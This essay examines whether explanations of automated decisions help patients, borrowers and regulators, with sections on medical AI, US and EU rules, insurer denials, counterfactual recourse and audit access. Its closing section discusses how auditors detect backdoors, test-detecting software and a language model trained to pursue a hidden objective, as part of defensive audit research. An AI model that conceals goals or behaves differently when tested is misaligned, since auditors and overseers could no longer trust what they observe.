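A US lender must give its reasons for refusing a loan, even if its model predicts defaults well. A doctor who uses a program to look for cancer on a scan has no similar duty to find out why it marked a particular spot. Some philosophers and doctors think doctors should not have such a duty. They argue that patients benefit from a correct diagnosis, and that researchers can measure how often a program is correct without knowing how it works.

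### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. London points out that doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing how they work. Lithium has helped people with bipolar disorder for decades, though nobody can fully explain why. *"Just" accuracy?*, which defends explainability, quotes London's remark that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. In London's view, such treatments are justified by evidence that they work. Researchers can collect the same kind of evidence about an opaque model, so doctors may rely on an accurate one without an explanation.

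London is right about medicine, and a convincing explanation can even do harm. In the 1980s cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. The reasoning seemed sound until a trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo. Of the 755 patients who took a drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

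The comparison with drugs is less secure for software, because lithium is the same substance in every pharmacy, while a model's accuracy depends on a hospital's patients, machines and record-keeping. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan checked a widely used program from Epic, a large health records software supplier, that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The program missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. London could fairly reply that further testing, rather than an explanation, exposed this problem. But then "proven accuracy" has to mean accuracy proven on patients like the doctor's own. Even that may not be enough, as shown by the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk.

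The comparison with lithium also confuses the question of how a drug works with the question of why a particular patient should take it. A psychiatrist can't say how lithium works but can tell a patient that she should take it because she has bipolar disorder and the drug prevents relapses in people who have it. If an opaque model makes the diagnosis, the doctor may also be unable to say why she should take the drug.

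Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that doctors who can't explain their decisions give less effective and less respectful care, even if the model they use is reliable. Chan would allow opaque models for patients in desperate situations, or where the doctor can confirm the result independently, as a writer can confirm a spellchecker's corrections. The second exception covers much of medicine. A radiologist can look at the spot a program marks and often see the tumour. But if a program predicts that a patient will die within a year, the doctor can't check the prediction this way.

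### Explanations that give false comfort

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a conclusion close to London's for different reasons. They accept that explanations would be useful but deny that current methods can explain an individual decision. For example, a doctor who sees a saliency map highlight part of a lung will tend to assume that the model responded to what a doctor would look for there. Babic and colleagues argued the same year that post-hoc explanations create a false sense of understanding because they come from a second, simpler model. Both groups want regulators to concentrate on thorough testing.

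Later reviews add to these objections. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* points to a lack of clinical testing, and *To explain or not to explain?* warns that doctors may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

This criticism of post-hoc methods is not a reason to avoid a readable scorecard that predicts equally well, or to withhold simpler information, such as which test results the program had and which were missing.

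### Consent, responsibility and the detection of errors

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues considered the question from technical, legal, medical and patients' perspectives in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020). They concluded that leaving explainability out of clinical software threatens basic values of medical ethics. They and others argue that patients need to know the reasons for a system's advice in order to consent to treatment, and that doctors need to know them in order to take responsibility and catch errors.

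The need for informed consent is a weaker reason to require explanations than it first appears. Patients need to understand what a treatment involves, its risks and the alternatives, but nobody expects a pathologist to explain the slide to them. Many people also seem willing to give up explanations for accuracy. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries in England, with 18 members each. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys for transplant, but valued explanations at least as highly for recruitment and criminal justice. Thirty-six people can't represent all patients, but the difference makes sense, because a job applicant can do more with an explanation than a stroke patient can.

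Reasons matter more when doctors want to stop treatment. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, families often dispute such decisions because nobody has made clear whether the treatment would fail or the hospital is rationing care. The paper suggests that a more accurate prediction might compensate for a lack of transparency. That is doubtful here, because even with a perfect estimate of the patient's chance of survival, the family would still need the doctors to tell them which reason applied. *"Just" accuracy?* also argues that a fair procedure for sharing out scarce medical resources requires explanations.

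*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* finds current explanation methods unsatisfactory, but says doctors should be able to identify the factors that were crucial to an output, partly because they may be legally liable for acting on it. It does seem unfair to blame a doctor for following advice that nobody could assess, but an explanation would make the blame fairer only if it helped the doctor assess the advice. Hospitals can also take responsibility for choosing and testing the program, which an individual doctor can't do. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* notes that people can at least question a colleague about a decision. Doctors can now question language models too, though the answers may not reflect how the model produced its advice.

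The claim that explanations help doctors catch errors is the easiest to test, and several groups have done so.

### Experiments with doctors

The best-known experiment appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients they also saw a model's estimates, and the researchers randomly chose which participants got a saliency map with those estimates. Some of the estimates came from deliberately biased models, including one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia.

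| What participants saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without a model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, and that difference could be due to chance. Two thirds of the participants had not known that such models could be systematically biased. The result is strong evidence against relying on saliency maps to protect patients, but it doesn't cover other kinds of explanation. Participants also worked online from written cases and could not examine patients.

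In 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two ways of explaining an AI system's advice to 220 doctors who read chest X-rays. One marked the relevant area of the image, and the other showed typical images from other patients. When the advice was correct, doctors were right 92.8% of the time with marked areas and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with marked areas and 26.1% with comparison images. Marking the area made doctors more likely to follow good advice but didn't help them reject bad advice.

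Recent trials have used language models, whose advice usually comes with fluent reasons. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, to receive either ordinary advice from a language model or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Doctors given the ordinary advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, so their training did not prevent the errors from lowering their scores.

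In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found that doctors' answers improved after they saw advice from GPT-4. Fifty US doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain. The patient was either a white man or a Black woman, and both described their symptoms in the same way. The doctors answered questions about the case, saw GPT-4's advice, and could then change their answers. Scores rose by similar amounts for both patients, from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. Some of the gain may have come from a second look at the case, because every doctor answered first without help. GPT-4 is far behind today's models, which probably give better advice but may be harder to doubt when they are wrong.

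In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a 2026 interview study, 17 of 22 participants were concerned about errors that a program presents with confidence. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake usually shows, for instance in a skipped examination or an uncertain voice, whereas a program's wrong answers sound as sure as its right ones.

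The experiments suggest that doctors follow both good and bad advice, and that the explanations tried so far do little to help them tell the two apart. The case for explanation in diagnosis is therefore weaker than its supporters assumed in 2020. Information about where a program works badly may be more useful, because a hospital can act on it before any doctor sees the advice.

### When US law treats advice as a medical device

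US law nevertheless gives the doctor's ability to check advice an important role. Software that helps diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and often means that the maker needs the agency's permission to sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted software for health professionals that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic instruments.
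- It uses medical information about the patient or general medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or offers recommendations, leaving the decision to the professional.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition makes explanation a substitute for government review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on these conditions, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, said it went beyond the statute. The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and revised it again on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the agency made the first revision without asking for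 public comment. The FDA now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is medically appropriate.

The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that makers state what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients. They should also list the data it needs and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether the software will suit their patients. With each recommendation, the software should show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply even to complex or secret software. The guidance is not binding, so a maker may meet the condition in another way.

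Most of this is the kind of evidence London wants. The FDA also says that it helps doctors to see how the software applied its logic to the patient. One of its examples is a program that suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a published guideline, so a doctor can check every step. A summary of an opaque model's training data and test results can help a doctor judge how far to trust it in general, but it doesn't show why the model made a particular recommendation. The guidance mentions machine learning as one possible method, so it does not exclude opaque models outright, but it doesn't fully explain how a doctor could review the basis of such a model's advice.

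Software for critical, urgent decisions can't qualify, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. A program that estimates someone's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may therefore escape regulation, but it counts as a device if it predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. The distinction is sensible, though Jabbour's participants followed biased advice even without an emergency.

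The first condition excludes image analysis from the exemption, however well the software explains its output. Congress left such programs under the rules that had applied to them for years. The FDA would tolerate a program that drafts a report from a radiologist's written findings, but a program that produces the findings from the image is a device. There is a practical case for this, since a doctor can compare a blood test with a guideline but can't retrace a calculation across a million pixels. Still, the statute draws the line by type of data, so a simple formula that measures a heart trace is a device, while a neural network that works on a table of test results may not be.

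### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

The FDA does not check exempt software before hospitals buy it. Much of it reaches doctors through electronic health records, and another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that holds those records. From the start of 2025, ONC's 2024 rule, known as HTI-1, required certified software that supplied a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them: who developed and paid for the tool, which uses are outside its scope, what data the developers trained and tested it on, and whether it uses demographic data.

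This duty is about to end. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposal known as HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the office's 60 certification criteria and all the requirements for these "model cards". The final rule, which ONC released in October 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still drops the model-card requirements. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, so the old requirements formally apply until then.

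According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC's reasons for the change were that doctors rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers are the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

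ONC is probably right about doctors at the bedside, who have little time to read about training data. But hospital staff need a developer's performance claims to compare them with actual performance, as the Michigan researchers did. Hospitals can still demand this information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though a small hospital will have less power to insist than a large chain. ONC's reference to the FDA is also unconvincing for tools exempt from FDA review. Their makers should disclose much of the same information to qualify for the exemption, but no agency checks in advance whether they have.

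### Scans, triage and public healthcare in the EU

In the EU, a patient usually can't use Article 86 of the AI Act to get an explanation of a program that reads scans. The article covers only the uses listed in Annex III. Most diagnostic software comes under a separate rule for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. The GDPR seldom helps either, because a doctor normally makes the final diagnosis.

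Annex III does include systems that rank patients for emergency care and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for public services, including healthcare. If a hospital's program puts someone with chest pain at the back of the queue, or a local authority relies on a score to refuse an elderly man home care, Article 86 could apply, though there are doubts about whether anyone can use it yet. The distinction is reasonable because both kinds of system decide who gets care first, or at all, and the people who lose out may want to challenge the decision. For someone in an ambulance, however, an explanation will come too late to affect the queue, and could only help in a later complaint or in correcting the system.

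### When an insurer stops paying

In a hypothetical case, Irene, aged 79, breaks her hip, and a radiologist uses a program that marks possible fractures on her X-ray. Everyone involved wants a correct diagnosis, the radiologist can inspect the marked area, and surgery will show whether the diagnosis was right. Published error rates for women of Irene's age would help the radiologist more than a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the program's output.

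Irene then moves to a rehabilitation centre. Her insurer's program predicts that patients like her need 17 days there, and on day 17 the insurer stops paying. She can't yet climb stairs and lives alone on the second floor. Even if the program predicts lengths of stay very accurately, that doesn't show she is ready to go home. If insurers made earlier patients leave by refusing to pay, an accurate program predicts when insurers stop paying rather than when patients recover. The insurer also saves money by refusing to pay, so Irene can't assume it wants to find its own mistakes.

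Patients have made similar allegations about nH Predict, a program that estimates how long people need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary supplied it. One, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after 19 days, although his doctors thought he needed more. The families put the program's error rate at over 90%, because patients won about nine in ten appeals. That figure is unreliable, since only about 0.2% of patients appealed and they may have had the strongest cases. UnitedHealth says the program guides care and does not decide coverage.

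In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two breach-of-contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had said in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about who made the decisions, and the plaintiffs may be able to win without showing how the program works.

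The case against Cigna concerns a much simpler program, PxDx, which compares the code for a test or procedure with the diagnosis on the claim and flags the claim if the two are not paired on an approved list. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to refuse over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says that the program speeds up payment for routine procedures and isn't AI. Policyholders sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. Neither this case nor the one against UnitedHealth appears to have led to a ruling on whether the refusals were lawful.

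PxDx shows that a readable rule is not enough. Anyone could explain such a refusal by saying that the diagnosis was not on the list for that test, but the policyholders complain that no doctor considered whether they needed the test anyway.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, addresses that complaint. An insurer's software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about groups. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and state regulators can inspect the software. The act does not help everyone, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves and private Medicare plans, where UnitedHealth used nH Predict. Federal rules have required private Medicare plans to consider each patient's circumstances since 2024. The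 Medicare agency has said that a predicted length of stay is not enough by itself to end coverage.

The value of requiring human review depends on how carefully the reviewer examines the case. King & Spalding's *The Rural Health Transformation Program* describes an Arizona law, due to take effect in July 2026, that requires an insurer's medical director to review each case individually and use independent medical judgement before a refusal. The director may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation, but the law does not specify how much weight the director can give to AI advice. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim would struggle to meet that standard, but one who spent two minutes agreeing with the software might meet it.

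Real review can make a large difference. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide in advance whether it will pay for certain treatments. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38), and those patients would have gone without approval if the AI's answer had been final. This isn't the AI's error rate, because it may have passed some of those cases on for a person to decide. The companies that supply the AI earn part of their pay from the money Medicare saves on refusals, which gives patients another reason to want a human decision.

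Irene therefore needs to know which coverage rule the insurer applied, what its file says about her, and who decided. If the file wrongly says she lives with her daughter on the ground floor, she can correct it, as Dana could have corrected her employment record. She needs this information quickly. If she has a private Medicare plan, the insurer has to warn her only two days before it stops paying. She must then appeal by noon on the day before payment ends to get a fast independent review. The insurer has to give her a detailed explanation, with the facts specific to her case, only after she appeals.

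## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Irene could get an accurate explanation in time and still be unable to use it. Researchers can test whether explanations are useful by giving them to people and seeing what they do next. The results have been disappointing, both with doctors and in the best-known experiments outside medicine. These experiments mostly involve people who act on a model's advice, such as loan officers. Researchers know much less about whether explanations help the people affected by the decisions.

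### Noticing a model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people correct a model's mistakes more often when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that added up weighted features. Some used a model with two features (floor area and number of bathrooms), and others used one with eight. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the prediction. The two models made almost identical predictions, so differences in behaviour came from what people could see.

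In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw eight features and no weights. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better by copying the model. The model greatly overvalued the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the $350,000 figure was on their screens.

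A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result, and the other two suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. When participants estimated every price before they saw the model, those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. A bank could apply this by having loan officers read the payslips before they see the score. The participants were online workers, though, and in the first two experiments they earned a flat fee of $2.50 however well they did. A loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day would have less to take in.

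*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested explanations of single answers. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Each version of each task had about 100 people. For the reviews, the researchers chose examples on which the AI was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone, so that each could make up for the other's errors. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that LIME picked out.

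On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks compared with showing the AI's answer and confidence. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An explanation that supports only one answer makes people more likely to accept it, whether or not it is right. Explanations written by an expert did not significantly improve results on the reviews either, so LIME's weaknesses were probably not the main problem.

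### What people say after a refusal

Few studies involve people who have been refused something, partly because taking part can hurt them. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) is based on interviews with ten applicants for US food assistance who had each been rejected at least once. The researchers kept the number small because talking about a rejection causes further shame.

Job seekers often complain that they get no reasons for rejection. A participant in *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) called the "complete lack of meaningful feedback after rejections" the most frustrating part of applying. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), participants described what they took to be instant, invisible rejections by software. They believed the software often judged a CV's layout, which is hard to get right without seeing it. They may have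 been right, but an applicant who has to guess why they were rejected can easily spend months fixing the wrong thing.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes two studies in which applicants reacted better to an employer when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. Their better reaction doesn't show that the reviews corrected any mistakes, and an employer might get the same goodwill from a token review.

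### Lawyers read the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge explanations of loan refusals against the GDPR. They approached about thirty experts, received nine completed questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. The experts took the role of a bank's in-house legal adviser. Each saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the customer, a pair of counterfactuals from DiCE, or a pair of if-then rules, one leading to refusal and the other to approval.

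The experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. Global SHAP did worst, because it gave no information about the customer's own case. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest the decision, but most did not think they would show whether it was lawful and fair. Only six people judged the counterfactuals, so a small majority means very little. One expert thought the counterfactuals would please customers by showing how to improve their creditworthiness, but could not see how anyone would use them to assess discrimination. The criticism is more serious because the researchers had told the experts to assume that the bank's explanations were honest.

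That expert's comment separates two purposes that counterfactuals are supposed to serve, recourse and contestability. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that recourse assumes the refusal was correct, while contestability allows that it was wrong. Someone can also understand a refusal perfectly and still have no recourse or way to contest it.

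### Advice on how to pass next time

In 2019 Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu gave recourse what *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) calls its canonical form for linear models. Their software looks for the cheapest action that would change the decision:

min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the applicant's data, f is the lender's model, a is a set of changes, and A(x) contains only changes she can make. For example, she can't become younger or have fewer past loans. Because the model is linear, the software can either find the easiest permitted set of changes that would get her approved or prove that none of those it considers would work. A lender can therefore count how many applicants would have no way to get approved before it uses a model. Developers can also train models so that more people have a way to get approved.

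A person may be unable to make even a permitted change, because the formula describes different data but not how to obtain them. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a job applicant who would have got an interview with one more internship. She may not be able to afford one if internships in her field are unpaid. One change can also cause others, as Ruth's new job would. Huang and Grote describe a proposal by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues to recommend actions and use a causal model to predict all their effects. This is better in principle, but lenders seldom know the causal links.

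A change can also raise someone's score without improving her situation. If a model lowers people's scores for having several credit cards, an applicant might get a loan by cancelling one, though her income and debts would stay the same. If she then couldn't repay, she would be worse off than if she had been refused. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup argued in 2023 that advice should therefore improve the real outcome, here repayment, as well as the model's prediction. Such advice again requires knowing what causes the outcome, which a model trained only to predict does not provide.

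The lender may also change its model before the applicant returns. Suppose Ruth's lender tells her to cut her credit utilisation to 45%, which takes her ten months. If the lender has retrained its model on newer loans by then, she might need 40%. Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Himabindu Lakkaraju showed in 2021 that retraining can make such advice invalid. They proposed looking for changes that would lead to approval under a range of slightly different models, but the applicant usually has to change more to meet this standard.

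Ruth's other details will change during those ten months too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes giving people a card with each counterfactual, explaining what they can safely conclude from it, such as whether it would still hold if other details changed. A promise from the lender to honour its advice for a year would be more useful. The lender would take some risk, since the new model might be stricter for good reason, but Ruth would know that her effort would count.

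### The loan that appeared twice

In an invented case, Nadia earns €3,000 a month and pays €900 towards her debts, including €600 for a car. The car finance company sold her loan to another firm, and the credit bureau now lists the loan under both companies. The lender's model therefore calculates her payments as €1,500, half her income, and rejects her loan application. What she can do depends on what the lender tells her.

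| What the lender tells Nadia | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| Her debts are too high for her income | Very little, unless she already suspects a mistake |
| She would have got the loan with an income of €3,750 | Look for a better-paid job |
| She would have got the loan if payments took up no more than 40% of her income | Work out that they take up 30%, so the lender must have a wrong figure |
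| Every debt on her file, with its source | See the car loan twice and find out whom to ask for a correction |
| The model's result without the duplicate | Show that the mistake changed the decision |

Both counterfactuals in the table are true, but only one helps her find the mistake. Huang and Grote, who discuss a similar mortgage application, argue that a single counterfactual rarely reveals the faults that would justify overturning a decision. Data errors are more or less random, so no rule for choosing a counterfactual can ensure that it reveals an error. They think lenders should ask people whether their records are correct.

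Discrimination is harder to find. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have succeeded if he had had another year's experience, or if he had been white. Software that looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might mention only the experience. Several characteristics can also matter in combination. A model might reject a woman of colour, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Testing every combination takes three counterfactuals for two characteristics and 31 for five.

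A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about someone unusual. In another of their examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual, that he would be at lower risk if he ate meat, is good evidence of a mistake, but only to someone who knows about his condition.

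Freiesleben and colleagues prove a related limit. An explanation might show, against common sense, that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. Even if common sense is right, the explanation proves only that the model is wrong about someone with similar data, as almost every model is. The researchers think that, by its own standards, a lender should reverse a decision if correcting the applicant's data would change it, or if she provides an important fact the model lacked.

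They also count disagreement between equally good models as evidence. If 30 of 100 such models would approve Nadia, a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. That doesn't mean her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if she really is too great a risk, all 70 models that refuse her are correct. The disagreement is still a good reason for a person to look at her file.

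### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Nadia could test the decision about her without the duplicate loan, and Kenji could test his with a different race. Since the person chooses the questions, the institution can't pick the answer that suits it best. The number has to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others.

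In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) suggests 50 queries on the version of the model that made the decision. Standard checks for discrimination would take 10 to 15 of them. In Stewart's example, a rejected job applicant aged 58 changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, above the pass mark of 0.60. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

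Stewart also examined 168 legal challenges to automated decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 when they had obtained evidence about how the system behaved, and in 1 of 11 when they had not. About 94% of challengers with evidence succeeded, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. Evidence therefore seems to matter far more than explanation, but Stewart warns that challengers with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. Stewart coded every case alone, and counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. That rule makes the problem worse, because people with strong cases can make such claims more easily. The data also don't show how well someone without a lawyer would use 50 queries.

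Many people wouldn't know what to ask. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes that software check each rejection for bias and attach any counterfactual it finds, without the candidate having to ask. She would learn, for instance, that she would have reached the next stage if details associated with her sex had not lowered her score. That would be valuable evidence, but the check would not reveal a factual error such as a wrong employment date. Employers would also be giving candidates evidence to use against them, so few are likely to do this unless the law requires it.

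### Justification instead of explanation

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that borrowers need a justification, meaning reasons the lender is prepared to defend, rather than a technical explanation. In Górski's view, a lender that passes on the output of developers' tools such as SHAP formally complies with the law but tells borrowers nothing they can act on. Górski thinks a bank can't just cite a score, any more than a judge can just write that an expert witness decided the case.

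A justification in this sense gives the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the decision. Nadia's might be that she pays €1,500 a month on an income of €3,000, that the lender considers anything over 40% unaffordable, and that her file contains no savings that would justify an exception. This is much better than a list of SHAP values because she can correct the €1,500, provide proof of savings or argue that the 40% limit is unreasonable.

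Nadia can check the facts, and a lawyer can check whether the law allows the limit, but neither can tell whether the limit decided her case. If the model had refused her because of her postcode, an employee could still have written the same justification in good faith. Górski accepts that language models could write convincing justifications that contain falsehoods, and suggests adding rules based on expert knowledge. These rules might catch an invented fact, but not an acceptable reason that had no effect on the decision.

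Comparing Nadia's case with others would be a better check. If 40% is really the limit, the lender should have refused other people above it too. If its records showed that it had approved 300 of the 1,000 applicants whose payments took up half their income, it would have to explain what made those 300 different. This check doesn't require tracing the model's calculations, but it does require access to the lender's records, which Nadia doesn't have. A justification therefore works best alongside evidence of how the system behaves. Two of the lawyers whom State and colleagues interviewed also wanted a justification as well as the explanation.

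### Sharing the work

Nadia would have to request her file, understand it, choose her queries and write a complaint, perhaps while she urgently needs the money. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could help. Experience seems to matter. In Stewart's data, government agencies and well-funded public interest groups obtained evidence in all 85 of their completed cases, though they may also have picked the most promising ones. But an hour of a case worker's time could cost more than several months of a €10-a-month phone contract like the one CK was refused.

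An ombudsman, such as the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, handles complaints without charging the customer and receives many about the same firms. If three people each report a car loan that appears twice, its staff can look for a common cause. They could also ask the lender for a new result without the disputed entry, so Nadia wouldn't have to learn how to query a model. But an ombudsman normally waits for a complaint, and people who are given a plausible reason rarely complain.

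A collective claim can help people who never noticed a mistake. Everyone whose loan the car finance company sold may have the same duplicate, and one case could get all their records corrected. But a collective claim would be too slow for someone who needs a loan this month, and it would not suit the man with thalassaemia, whose complaint depends on his own medical history.

Lenders could prevent many of these disputes by showing applicants their data before running the model. Nadia could delete the duplicate in a minute. Case workers and ombudsmen could then spend their time on complaints about discrimination and poor predictions, which applicants can rarely investigate alone.

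## How can a regulator or auditor inspect a system?

A regulator investigating such a complaint can run the model, examine the records and compare thousands of decisions instead of relying on the lender's explanation. How much it can find out depends on the access that the lender or the software's provider gives it.

### Four levels of access

| What the examiner gets | What this can establish | What remains unknown |
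|---|---|---|
| Documents | The system's purpose, and the data and tests its developer reports | Whether the documents match the system in use |
| The ability to submit test cases | How the system treats those cases | How it treats cases nobody tried |
| The model's parameters | For trees, exactly which inputs the model can use; for neural networks, some of what it has learned | Whether this model made the past decisions |
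| Training data and logs | Where a flaw came from, and what happened to real people | Anything nobody recorded |

Documents are the easiest place to start, and an auditor can sometimes find a problem from them alone, for example that a lender trained its model only on loans from boom years. But documents can be wrong about how well a system works. Epic's sepsis prediction program was much less accurate at the University of Michigan's hospital than the company had reported, and only researchers with access to patient records could discover this.

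An examiner who can submit test cases no longer depends on such claims. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the least access an auditor should accept, because the outputs show how the system behaves, whatever is inside it. That holds only if the examiner is testing the same system that makes decisions about customers. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions during it. An examiner should therefore send some test cases through the ordinary application form.

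In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that test cases are not enough. Nobody can try every possible input, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Suppose an employee of Dana's bank secretly altered the model to approve anyone who asks for exactly €7,413.68. If applicants can request any amount from €1,000 to €20,000, to the cent, 100,000 tests with random amounts would have about a 5% chance of including that amount.

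With the parameters of a boosted-tree model, software could find the altered branch in seconds. It could also list every input the trees use, which would prove that the model never uses an applicant's recorded sex directly. Software can't produce such a list for a neural network. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with the network's parameters can use gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, or retrain it slightly to see whether hidden abilities emerge. The auditor can also test whether something like the user's politics can be detected in the network's internal activity. If it can't, that is better evidence of equal treatment than any number of test conversations, but a network that does contain this information may not use it.

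A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic supports the case for giving auditors more access. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only submit prompts, failed. Four teams is a very small sample, and because the fourth lacked both the parameters and the data, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

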